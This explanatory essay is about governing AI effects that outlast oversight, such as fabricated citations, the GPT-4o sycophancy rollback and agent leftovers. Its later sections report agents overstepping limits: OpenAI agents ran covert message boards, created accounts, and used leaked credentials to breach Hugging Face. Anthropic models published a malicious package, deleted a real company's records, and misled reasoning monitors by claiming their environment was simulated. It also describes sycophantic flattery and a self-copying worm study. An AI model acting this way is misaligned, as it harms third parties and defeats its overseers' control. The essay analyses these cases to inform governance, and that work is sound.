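# Governing the effects of AI systems that outlast human oversight

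## What does it mean for an AI system's effects to outlast oversight?

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 146,932 references to non-existent works entered four large scientific archives in 2025, in the papers added there. Chatbots probably invented these references, and they had finished answering long before anyone read the papers. Switching those chatbots off now would not remove any of the references.

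Most AI governance, by companies and legislatures alike, deals with systems that are about to be released or already running. A system's effects can continue after it stops running, and a few terms help describe how.

A *checkpoint* is a fixed moment, such as a pre-release test or an approval, when someone decides whether an AI system may go ahead. *Oversight* is broader. People oversee a system when they observe it and have the authority and means to correct or stop it. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) describes oversight as a capacity to monitor, interpret and intervene that extends beyond procedural checkpoints. Someone who can read a system's logs but cannot stop it does not oversee it in this sense, nor does someone who can stop it but cannot see what it is doing.

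*Persistence* means that an effect continues after the system that caused it has stopped, or after people have stopped watching. The false references persist in this sense. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 preprints (papers posted before peer review) from the biology archive bioRxiv to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the non-existent references were still there. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, whose group ran a separate audit of biomedical papers, says in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) that the contamination "does not go away when the AI gets better". Persistence does not measure harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which applies the word to AI-driven processes, notes that a long-running process may stay within tight limits while one brief action has lasting consequences. It also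 notes that persistence does not require the system to want to preserve itself. Memory, scheduled tasks and an institution's dependence are enough.

An effect *propagates* when it produces further effects of the same kind without new action by the original operator. A researcher who copies a false reference from an earlier paper propagates it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries in Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, that match no real publication but are already cited in other papers. They also expect future models to learn false references from the papers used to train them, but they did not measure this. The spread of false references did not begin with AI. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay (2025) points to false references in papers that apparently predate chatbots and attributes them to typing errors and careless copying, but doubts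 whether the dates on such poor papers are right.

A *diffuse effect* is one spread so thinly over people or time that no single case reveals it. Topaz's group found 4,046 likely fakes among 97.1 million verified references, by the count in CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (Retraction Watch prints 4,406, presumably with two digits swapped). That is about one in 24,000, and 91% of the affected papers had only one or two. A reader who fails to find one title will reasonably suspect a typing error. Zhao and colleagues got around this by not trying to judge single references at all. They looked up the titles of 111 million references in bibliographic databases, took the share without a match before late 2022 as the normal rate of error, and counted only the excess over that rate as AI's contribution. The excess is a property of the whole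 literature. (Their data ran to August 2025, so the figure for the full year assumes that the trend held until December.)

### Oversight and control

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish "control" from "oversight". Control means technical and operational measures that act before or during a system's operation to prevent failures, such as a programmed limit or a person who must approve each step. Oversight is either a policy and governance function or something done after the event, such as reviewing logs, hearing appeals or imposing liability. It detects failures, repairs them, or gives firms a reason to prevent the next one. They also count red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail before release, as oversight, but add that it prevents failures only if the findings lead to some control. They call control and oversight together "supervision",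 which is close to what most people mean by oversight in the broad sense.

The distinction between control and oversight matters here because control cannot act on a system that has stopped. Any response to the effects after that point is oversight in the narrow sense, which Manheim and Homewood acknowledge has limits. Somebody has to detect the failure and be able to reverse it or at least soften its consequences. Banks sometimes manage both, when they catch a fraud in time to reverse the payment. Many other effects are detected late or cannot be reversed.

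### From testing to withdrawal

The people who can see a system and the people who can stop it change over its life, and they are often different people.

| Stage | Who can observe | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The developer, and any outside testers it admits | The developer, which can halt the test or hold the system back |
| Release | The developer; auditors and regulators where they have access | The developer; an authority, where the law lets it refuse or attach conditions |
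| Use | Users and deployers (organisations that put the system to work) see its outputs; the developer sees what passes through its own servers | Users within their own task; deployers within their own service; the developer if it hosts the system |
| Withdrawal | Whoever kept the logs; the people who live with the consequences | Whoever holds each leftover, such as the host of a file or the keeper of a record |

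An AI system can affect the outside world before it reaches its first checkpoint, even during testing, which should be easy to oversee because the developer controls everything. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a model under test that put a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

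A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can still change it or shut it down after release, but a developer that publishes the model's parameters for download cannot.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that developers, deployers and users ought to share the oversight of AI agents (systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code runner or an account), but that at present it falls almost entirely on users. During use, this leaves oversight to the people with the narrowest view, since a user sees only one task. Even that view can be poor. Manheim and Homewood give the example of AI-written changes to complex software. Automated tests can catch some faults, but real-time human oversight means little because often even the software's developers do not understand what a given change will do. If the change does its damage a year later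 in another part of the program, the user who approved it may have left.

Withdrawal is the stage of an AI system's life with the fewest people assigned to it. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) argues that governance frameworks treat it as only a technical shutdown. The broader term, *decommissioning*, means taking a system out of use and dealing with what it leaves behind.

### Three ways oversight ends

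Sometimes an operator switches the system off, which is the case people usually have in mind. This stops new outputs, but nobody can then correct an existing effect by fixing the system, and an audit that needs a running system can't be carried out. Any remedy has to work on the effect directly, by amending a record, deleting a file or compensating a person.

In other cases the system, or something it made, leaves its operator's reach and keeps operating. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, are the clearest example. Manheim and Homewood observe that the developer of an open-weight chatbot will generally have no oversight of it when other people deploy it, and that those people can bypass its built-in controls through further training. They call this "perfectly reasonable", provided the developer can justify the release by arguing that certain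 misuse is impossible, that misuse by others is not its responsibility, or (the usual case for open-source software) that the foreseeable misuse is small compared to the benefits. Oversight may also pass to somebody else. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own machines might watch it more closely than the developer ever did, but no single party can correct all the copies.

The remaining possibility is harder to notice. The system still runs, its operator may watch it attentively, and nobody watches the effect. The companies behind the chatbots can monitor their services all day without learning what happens to a reference once a user has pasted it into a manuscript. The archives and journals do have checkpoints, but a checkpoint looks at one manuscript at a time, and Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references in submissions to arXiv, a large preprint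 archive, passed its moderators. (Moderators there do not systematically check reference lists, so this is less a failure of their work than a sign that the job belonged to no one.)

Oversight can lapse without anyone deciding to end it. Manheim and Homewood imagine a self-driving car whose failsafe is to pull over and wait for instructions. This works as long as someone is inside to notice, but if the operator starts using the car for unaccompanied deliveries, it can pull over as designed without anyone noticing. Feedback can also hide an effect, as in their example of predictive policing. A forecast sends officers to a district, where they record more crime, and the new records mislead the people monitoring the data by appearing to confirm the forecast.

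These endings can overlap. For example, an operator may switch off an agent while a package it published continues to circulate and nobody counts the machines that install it.

### What carries an effect forward

Effects get past the end of oversight by way of four main carriers:

- Agents' persistent state: what an agent leaves stored or running, such as memory, scheduled tasks, files, published code or access rights.
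- Copied models and outputs: downloaded parameters, and text, images or code that other people have saved, republished or used as training data.
- Organisations and people: routines, categories and records that took shape around a system, and skills that staff lost while relying on it.
- Whole populations: small changes in what very many people read, write, believe or decide, which show up only in aggregate.

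The false references start as copied outputs, but they become an effect on a population if they slowly change which scientists get credit. Zhao and colleagues report some evidence of this. When a false reference names a real author, that author tends to have published more and to be cited more than authors named in comparable real references.

### A simple model of what shutdown does

Some arithmetic shows why switching a system off can be sufficient in one case and nearly useless in another. The following model is an illustration and not an estimate of anything. Let S(t) be the stock of effects that exist in month t:

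S(t+1) = (1 − d + g) S(t) + a

Here a is the number of new effects the system causes each month, d is the share of existing effects that fades or gets repaired in a month, and g is the share that reproduces in a month. Suppose a system starts from zero, causes 1,000 effects a month for 12 months, and then shuts down, and that 10% of effects fade each month. With no reproduction, the stock is 1,000 after one month, 1,900 after two (900 survivors and 1,000 new ones), and so on. The table shows where the stock ends up for three values of g.

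| Share that reproduces each month (g) | Stock at shutdown | Stock a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 7,180 | about 2,030 |
| 5% | about 9,190 | about 4,970 |
| 12% | about 13,400 | about 17,000 |

Shutdown sets a to zero but doesn't change d or g. From then on the stock is multiplied by (1 − d + g) every month, so it shrinks if d is larger than g and grows if g is larger. The size of the stock on the day of shutdown doesn't reliably predict which will happen. The stock in the bottom row is less than twice the stock in the top row on that day, but more than eight times as large a year later.

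Halving a, for instance through stricter tests before release, halves the stock at every later date, but in the bottom row the smaller stock still grows by 2% a month. Raising d from 10% to 14% after shutdown, or cutting g from 12% to 8%, would turn that growth into a slow decline. Manheim and Homewood suggest a crude metric for oversight that applies here, which multiplies the share of cases covered by the share of those detected and the share of those remedied. If reviewers cover 80% of the effects, detect half of what they cover and repair half of what they detect, they remove 20%. Each factor limits the total, so excellent repair achieves little where detection is poor.

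For the false references, the best-known quantity is a. Zhao and colleagues' monthly estimates for August 2025 add up to about 12,700 across the four archives. There are only hints about d. Retraction Watch reports that publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the affected papers in Topaz's audit, which suggests very slow repair, but the audit ran up to February 2026 and some of those papers were only weeks old. The 85.3% that survived from preprint to publication is a rate per publication, not per month. Nobody has measured g. When two papers share the same non-existent reference, one author may have copied it from the other, or a chatbot may have invented the same title twice, which would count towards a. The evidence supports persistence firmly and propagation more weakly, but it doesn't show whether the stock would shrink if every chatbot stopped tomorrow.

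The model leaves out that real rates vary over time, that growth runs out of places to spread to, and that one effect may matter more than ten thousand others. It also assumes that a falls to zero, which is true when an operator switches off the only copy. If others are running copies, they keep adding effects after the original operator has stopped, and if the system is still running unwatched, a has not fallen at all.

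S also does not distinguish harm from benefit. A correct software repair persists after the agent that wrote it has stopped, and it spreads when other programmers copy it. A user who learned some statistics from a chatbot keeps the knowledge. Even the contaminated papers probably contain real and useful references that their authors would not have found without the same tools. A rule that made everything fade faster would remove these benefits too, so anyone who wants to raise d or lower g has to specify for which effects, and has to be able to tell those effects from the others.

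## Why do checks before release miss later effects?

In the stock model above, a check before release can lower only a, the number of new effects each month, and only for effects that it reveals. TRENDS Research, a think tank, calls the usual arrangement a "checkpoint model" in *The Post-Deployment Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Someone assesses a system, approves it, and then presumes that it complies until something goes visibly wrong. TRENDS Research argues that this suits static technologies but works poorly for AI systems, whose behaviour can shift with updates and new data.

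That is true, but a system that never changed at all could still have effects that its testers missed. There are five separate reasons:

- The check examines the system and not what the system leaves behind.
- The test is short.
- Some effects appear only when many people use the system.
- People change in response to the system.
- The remedies available after release act on the system and not on its effects.

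The point about remedies explains why a missed effect is serious, not why checks miss it. For each of the other four points, if a better check before release would have found the effect, the fault lies with the particular test rather than with testing before release in general.

### Collingridge's dilemma

*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, gives the best-known general account of the problem. He argued that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them and can still change the technology. These two conditions rarely hold at the same time. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its social consequences to justify changing it. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as he wrote in a passage quoted by Genus and Stirling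 in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018).

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but they could not have foreseen air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Those problems are now plain, but cars are hard to change, partly because so many other technologies depend on them. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a later restatement of the dilemma, adds that control also faces political resistance, because groups with an interest in keeping a technology form around it and obstruct effective control.

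Collingridge thought prediction hopeless, so he advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning those where they can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and then undo it at little expense. Croy objects that ease of correction costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. If people knew nothing about the future, they might as well choose a path of development at random. Croy thinks prediction is a matter of degree. Forecasters in 1990 could say much more about the consequences of the electric car than anyone in 1908 could say about those of the petrol car.

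This seems right for AI as well. Tests before release predict some effects better than others. Testers can find out fairly reliably whether a model will answer a dangerous chemistry question, but they have much less evidence about whether its users will still write their own letters in five years.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how checks before release failed to stop the update.

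Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests, hands-on trials by expert staff, safety evaluations and an A/B test, in which a small number of users received the new version. The automated test results generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results and decided to launch, which it now considers a mistake.

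The good test results may have been partly circular. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's A/B tests judge models by measures that include the same ratings. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes weakened the one that had been holding sycophancy in check. A model trained to please people as they read a response will do well on a test of whether it does so, and a larger A/B test would probably have produced the same misleading result with more precision. In its first post on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

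OpenAI reversed the update quickly, completing the rollback roughly five days after the rollout began. It watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation), and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

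This case is weaker evidence against checks before release in general than it seems, because a test for sycophancy could have caught the problem. OpenAI said it would add such tests. The case also doesn't fit the second half of Collingridge's dilemma, since control was neither costly nor slow. OpenAI hosted the model and still had the old version, and few people can have come to depend on a version that was a few days old.

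The GPT‑4o case is better evidence for the point about remedies. The rollback changed what ChatGPT would write next but did nothing about what people had already read. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. If one of them had quit a job with the model's encouragement, the rollback would not have restored the job. OpenAI lists changes to its testing, approvals and communication, but no step to find out what users had done with the advice. It also reports no cases of users acting on the advice, so the size of the lasting effect is unknown.

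### Leftovers, delays and numbers

A test for sycophancy covers what a model writes, but not what remains after the model has finished, such as a file, a scheduled task or an altered record. This is probably the easiest gap in testing to narrow, because testers can inspect the test environment after each run and list everything the system created or changed. They also have to look outside the environment, since the malicious package from Anthropic's evaluations turned up on a public registry.

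Inspection can't find an effect that arises only once other people get involved. In the case of the false references, a developer could have roughly estimated a by measuring, before release, how often its chatbot invents a reference. It could not have measured d or g, because those depend on what authors, journals and databases later do with a false reference, and a test environment contains none of them.

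The length of the test is harder to fix, because longer testing conflicts with the release schedule. OpenAI says it made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. A trial long enough to detect an effect that takes six months to appear would outlast two successive versions. A developer could still run long trials and apply the results to later versions, assuming that each version is much like the last. The April update gives reason to doubt that assumption, because each of its changes had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy.

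Checks before release can miss harms that are rare. Suppose an update gets one user in 100,000 into serious trouble. A trial with 10,000 users has only about a one in ten chance of including any case, while a release to 500 million users would include about 5,000. To have a 95% chance of including at least one case, a developer would need a trial of about 300,000 users, which is already a small release. Someone would still have to recognise that the update had caused the harm.

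Some effects also appear only across a whole set of outputs. In *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution*, Skumanich and Kim (2026) imagine a writing assistant that several teams in an organisation use. Every text it produces is appropriate and helpful, but over time the same narrative structures recur in unrelated work. They argue that tests of single prompts and responses can't reveal this. They offer no data for the example, and it supports a narrower claim than theirs. Before release, a tester could generate a thousand texts for different tasks and measure how alike they are, but couldn't tell how many teams would adopt the assistant, how heavily they would edit its drafts, or whether they would start copying from one another.

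### A lending rule that passes its test

People also change because of what a system decides about them, so the population that the system meets later is no longer the one in the test data. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, worked this out for bank loans. They assume that a borrower who repays gains 75 points of credit score and one who defaults loses 150. If ρ is the chance that a borrower repays, the expected change in score is

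75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150

This is above zero only if ρ is greater than 2/3. A borrower with a 90% chance of repaying gains 52.5 points on average, and a borrower with a 40% chance loses 60. To get the change in a group's average score, one adds up the expected changes of everyone who receives a loan and divides by the size of the group. (Liu and colleagues treat a refusal as leaving the score unchanged.)

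If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank breaks even on borrowers with an 80% chance of repaying. Borrowers with a 67% to 80% chance would therefore gain on average from loans that the bank doesn't want to make. A rule that pushes the bank to lend somewhat more helps these borrowers, but pushing it much further does harm.

An example with made-up numbers shows how. A smaller group has 100 members, of whom 30 have a 90% chance of repaying a loan and 70 have a 40% chance. A larger group has 900 members, of whom 630 have a 90% chance and 270 have a 40% chance. A bank that seeks only profit lends only to people with a 90% chance. Suppose a regulator then requires equal approval rates in both groups, known as demographic parity. The bank could comply by refusing good customers in the larger group or by accepting bad risks in the smaller one. Refusing good customers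 would cost it more, so it approves 70% of each group.

| | Profit alone | Equal approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group approved | 70% | 70% |
| Smaller group approved | 30% | 70% |
| Change in smaller group's average score | +15.75 points | −8.25 points |

An auditor who compares approval rates on the day of release finds a large gap under the profit rule and none under the equal-rate rule, so the equal-rate rule passes. The 40 additional borrowers then lose an average of 60 points each, and their total loss is larger than the other 30 borrowers' total gain.

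Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated lending using a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times the profit on a repaid loan, equal approval rates lowered the average score of the black group. Profit-seeking alone did not, and neither did "equality of opportunity", which equalises approval rates among people who would repay. When a default cost ten times the profit, none of the three rules lowered the group's average. Neither fairness criterion is always better for a group, since Liu and colleagues also found settings in which equal approval rates help it and equality of opportunity harms it.

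Liu and colleagues also prove that both criteria can leave a disadvantaged group better off than profit-seeking does, and they show that harm becomes less likely if the bank has been underestimating that group's ability to repay. Their results are therefore not a case against fairness rules. The 75 and 150 points are modelling choices, not measurements, and the analysis covers a single round of lending.

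However, an auditor who knew the chances of repayment and the likely changes in score could have calculated the decline before the first loan. The auditor lacked a model of these outcomes. With an accurate one, Liu and colleagues argue, a bank could aim directly at raising the group's average score while keeping lost profit within a set limit. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) describes a related training method, in which an algorithm looks for the most accurate classifier that satisfies limits on delayed harm. The method needs a measure of the delayed impact that a deployed model had on each person in the data, so it can check a new model only if somebody has followed up the people affected by an earlier one.

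Perdomo and colleagues generalized this problem in 2020 as *performative prediction*. Each version of a model, θ, induces its own population, D(θ), which nobody can observe until after deployment. Two rules that a developer compares on the same test data will therefore later be applied to different populations. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, apply this idea to a version of Liu's lending model and reach a more hopeful result. A fairer rule usually looks worse for the bank on test data, but when each rule is evaluated on the population it induces, the fairer one can be at least as good for both sides and better for one of them.

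Suppose fairness means improving the position of the worst-off group without lowering anyone's approval rate. A fairer rule can then earn the bank more whenever accepting a disadvantaged applicant at the bank's break-even point leaves that person less costly to the bank than a refusal would. This might happen with Liu's numbers, where a borrower at the 80% break-even point gains 30 points on average and so may come back as a better customer. A test on old data can therefore pass a harmful rule or make a good one look too expensive.

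Both lending models include what happens to people but leave out how people adapt, which may be harder to foresee. OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. Testers who designed their checks around the earlier uses would have had little reason to look for the harm sycophancy does when people seek personal advice.

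### Reviews after release

Developers can reply that they keep checking for problems after release. OpenAI's preparedness framework provides extensive testing before launch for known frontier risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the company expects real-world use to help reveal subtler or emerging problems. EU law also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release.

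Such reviews compensate well for the shortness of tests. Two days of watching real use revealed what OpenAI's whole release process had let through. Reviews also partly address the problem of numbers, because a developer that hosts a model can look across all of its traffic. Skumanich and Kim suggest watching for aggregate signals, such as a sudden jump in the volume of output or the same structure appearing in unrelated contexts, without following individual users. This protects privacy, but it also prevents reviewers from finding out what later happened to any user.

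Reviewers need a comparison group to learn how a system has changed people. An A/B test includes one, but a full release removes it. If ChatGPT's users are worse at making decisions a year from now, reviewers will struggle to tell whether ChatGPT was the cause unless they can compare those users with similar people who didn't use it. A developer could keep a comparison group by withholding an update from some users for longer, but those users would miss the benefits if the update is good.

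The wrong measure can also falsely reassure reviewers. Valdrighi and colleagues show that a bank that judges itself by the accuracy of its decisions may see its results improve after deployment because applicants have become less creditworthy. Suppose a bank refuses people who have a 40% chance of repaying, so that 60% of its refusals are correct. If those people's circumstances then worsen and their chance of repaying falls to 10%, 90% of the refusals are correct, and a review that tracked only accuracy would record an improvement.

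Reviews help least with leftovers and remedies. In the stock model, they can lower *a* sooner, but on their own they don't change *d*. After the April update, OpenAI announced six changes to its process, five about testing and approval and one about communication with users.

Much of the evidence about a system's later effects reaches the organisations that use it rather than its developer, and many of those organisations don't look for it. TRENDS Research cites a 2025 survey in which fewer than half of organisations monitored their deployed AI systems for accuracy, drift and misuse. Among small companies, 9% did.

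## What can an AI agent leave behind after its run ends?

An agent's run ends when the process driving it stops, because the agent has finished its task, the time limit has passed or someone has pressed stop. Anything the agent stored, started or changed elsewhere remains. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys this persistent state, which includes memory as well as lists of open tasks, permissions, credentials, triggers for later action, and commitments to outsiders, such as a half-completed purchase. In the 435 works the survey classified, researchers paid more attention to storing and retrieving state than to governing it, repairing it or giving it up.

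### Six kinds of leftover

An agent can leave behind stored memory, which consists of notes it writes to a file or database outside its own process so that a later run can read them. Ding and colleagues point out that an old summary can override newer evidence simply because the agent retrieves it more readily. An attacker can also plant a false memory that takes effect long after their session ends. Deleting the original entry may not help if the agent has already condensed it into a summary stored elsewhere.

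An agent's scheduled tasks can run after the agent has stopped, because a separate program, the scheduler, starts them at the set time. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) describes a variant in which a program starts a task if it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, so stopping the agent sets off the task.

The sub-agents and programs that an agent launches run as separate processes, possibly on other machines. Stopping the agent doesn't necessarily stop them, and a sub-agent may have launched more sub-agents by then.

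Published code ends up on other people's computers. Removing it from a public registry prevents further downloads but doesn't delete the copies people have already installed.

A setting changed by an agent, such as a new user account or a loosened access rule, remains part of the system after the run ends. To undo the change, somebody has to notice it and know what the old setting was.

Credentials, such as passwords and access tokens (temporary digital keys that programs use), work until they expire or the service that issued them cancels them. The service isn't notified when an agent stops. If the agent copied a credential somewhere others can read it, anyone who finds it can still use it.

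### OpenAI's agents and their message board

Four of these six kinds turn up in the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. OpenAI's technical report traces the events back to 12 May, when an agent in a training run needed a file that it could not reach. It could access Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI hosted for its isolated test environments, and it left a file there with a note asking other agents to upload the missing one. The next day other agents began to find such notes, and over time they added their own. OpenAI had given the agents shared credentials for fetching packages, so they could do this without exploiting a security flaw.

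OpenAI had meant most of these agents to work separately. But notes remained after the run that produced them, so an agent could pick up where an earlier one had stopped. The notes also propagated, because each one could lead to more notes.

On 26 June, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation obtained administrator access to Artifactory. One of them created a permanent user account, and over the following week agents installed plugins that let them run commands on the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to an evaluation in which agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use brought Artifactory down. Responders found the account, the plugins and changed settings on 5 July, nine days after the agent created the account.

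OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board that used folder names as messages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent could create these folders without logging in, so revoking credentials had not closed that route.

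Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) describes the early-July response as a not entirely successful attempt to stop the messaging. But according to OpenAI's later account, the rebuild cleared the first board as a side effect, and the leaders responsible for the response did not know that the board existed or why it mattered.

Besides files, a tendency towards unauthorised communication may have survived the rebuild. OpenAI had trained the model that created the new board during the weeks when agents could use the old one. Its later analysis found that severe forms of unauthorised communication became more common over a training run that contributed to this model. If the tendency was in the model's parameters, cleaning the server could not have removed it. This evidence is only suggestive. OpenAI believes the behaviour grew out of training in which agents were supposed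 to communicate, and a capable agent might have thought of using folder names without any experience of the first board. OpenAI has since quarantined the model's parameters.

On 10 July an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the board, where agents in later evaluations could use them. Between 11 and 13 July agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Some agents also copied private evaluation data into a public Hugging Face dataset, and one gained a foothold in a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also mentions a user's account at another, unnamed service.

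Stopping OpenAI's agents could not remove what they had left behind. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials OpenAI had found in its investigation, but Hugging Face had already done so. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this was how OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same attack.

There is little outside evidence about the earlier months, so most of what is known about the first board comes from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to analyse only the events from 7 to 13 July.

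### A package that lasted an hour

The malicious package from Anthropic's evaluations was available for a much shorter time. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had put it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, which removed it within an hour. In a later assessment, Anthropic says it believes that all 15 systems that ran the package belonged to security companies, which install new packages in closed environments to inspect them. But one company's scanner leaked its credentials while installing the package. The model used them to get into that company's live database, and removing the package did not revoke the credentials.

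An hour would have been a long time for a popular package. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an ordinary attack on LiteLLM, a widely used Python library, in which the malicious version stayed up for 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI puts normal traffic at about 1,700 installs a minute and estimates that 40% to 50% of them fetched the latest version automatically. At those rates, 100,000 to 130,000 installs would have fetched the malicious version before PyPI quarantined it. (The number of affected machines would be lower, since automated systems install the same library again and again.)

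In another of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Ending the test did not restore the records or retrieve the data.

### How long discovery took

The two companies have published enough dates to work out how long these events went unnoticed. In the table, discovery means the date when someone at the company that ran the agents recognised what had happened. Where the company gives only a month, the range covers the whole month.

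| Event in 2026 | Act | Discovery | Public disclosure | Days to discovery | Days to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: first message board | 12 May | about 26 May | 5 August | about 14 | 85 |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face breach | 11 July | 20 July | 21 July | 9 | 10 |
| Anthropic: earliest of the first three incidents | April | 24 July | 30 July | 85–114 | 91–120 |
| Anthropic: fourth incident | January | August | after 31 August | 182–242 | more than 212 |

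According to Hugging Face's own timeline (reported in Fortune, 2026), the attack started on 9 July. This start date would add two days to each lag in that row. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

The 14-day figure for the message board is favorable to OpenAI. An internal team saw an agent using the board in late May, but the people who handled the July outage did not know about it.

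Most of the delay in discovering the incidents at Anthropic came before the company started looking. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, and had found three incidents by the next day. It dated the earliest to April and did not date the package separately. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. This first review covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of others in which Claude had also had internet access. Anthropic found the fourth incident in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts without finding another case as serious.

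Anthropic could search for an incident from January only because it had kept the transcripts, so a rule that deleted everything at the end of each run would have destroyed the evidence as well. But transcripts can mislead monitors. The new monitors Anthropic tested, which read a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model kept asserting that its surroundings were simulated and the monitors accepted this.

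### An agent built to copy itself

Anthropic reports that Claude did not copy itself out of the test environment in any of the first three incidents. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, studied software that they had built to copy itself. They ran it 15 times, for seven days each time, on an isolated network of 33 machines in which they had planted common security weaknesses. On average the worm gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them. Copies made further copies, for up to seven generations and about five on average. (The paper gives the share of the network that the worm broke into as 73.8%, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure matches 23.1 out of the 31.3 weaknesses that the worm identified.)

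In the stock model, this is a case where g stays positive after a falls to zero. Stopping the first copy would not have stopped the others, and because the worm used an open-weight model, no AI company could have cut off its access to the model.

The study is a preprint still under peer review. The researchers put a weakness on every machine, whereas a real network might have fewer weaknesses, and its staff might respond when they see an attack. But the researchers also deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, which a criminal would probably add. The results show that such software can spread under these conditions, but they provide little evidence about whether an agent with some other task would start to copy itself.

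### Shutting down everything an agent started

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, sorts deployments by who governs the agents. One organisation may govern all of them, several organisations may share an environment under agreed rules, or agents may meet on public infrastructure where nobody is in charge. From the first case to the third, controls depend increasingly on someone other than the organisation that deployed the agent.

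Lu's proposal for "coordinated shutdown" belongs to the simplest of these settings, where an evaluator controls the whole test environment. It would work roughly like this:

1. During the run, the environment records every program, task and sub-agent that each agent starts, along with the permissions they use. The agents can't alter these records.
2. When a run meets a condition for stopping, a shutdown controller looks up all the related work.
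3. The controller disables anything that would start when the agent falls silent. If other people rely on a service that the agent provides, a trusted replacement takes it over.
4. The controller stops the agent, cancels running and pending tasks, disables schedules and revokes access.
5. It also disables saved instructions and changed settings that could restart the work, and stops further work that other agents have begun because of them if necessary.
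6. A separate verifier checks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access.
7. People review the findings, and any stored state that they plan to reuse, before they allow a restart.

The verifier can check whether a process is still running without understanding what the agent was trying to do. But it can confirm only the conditions it checks, so a verifier that looked only for running processes would have passed a server full of notes. Lu proposes that people review stored state before reuse, which might have caught the notes if the reviewers had understood them.

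The proposal also depends on good records, because if they are incomplete, the controller has to stop more than it needs to, which interrupts unrelated work. OpenAI's agents present a harder problem. They passed work to one another through files and folder names, which a system that records delegation through official tools would have missed. An environment could instead record every write to a shared service, but somebody would then have to find the few requests for help among many ordinary files.

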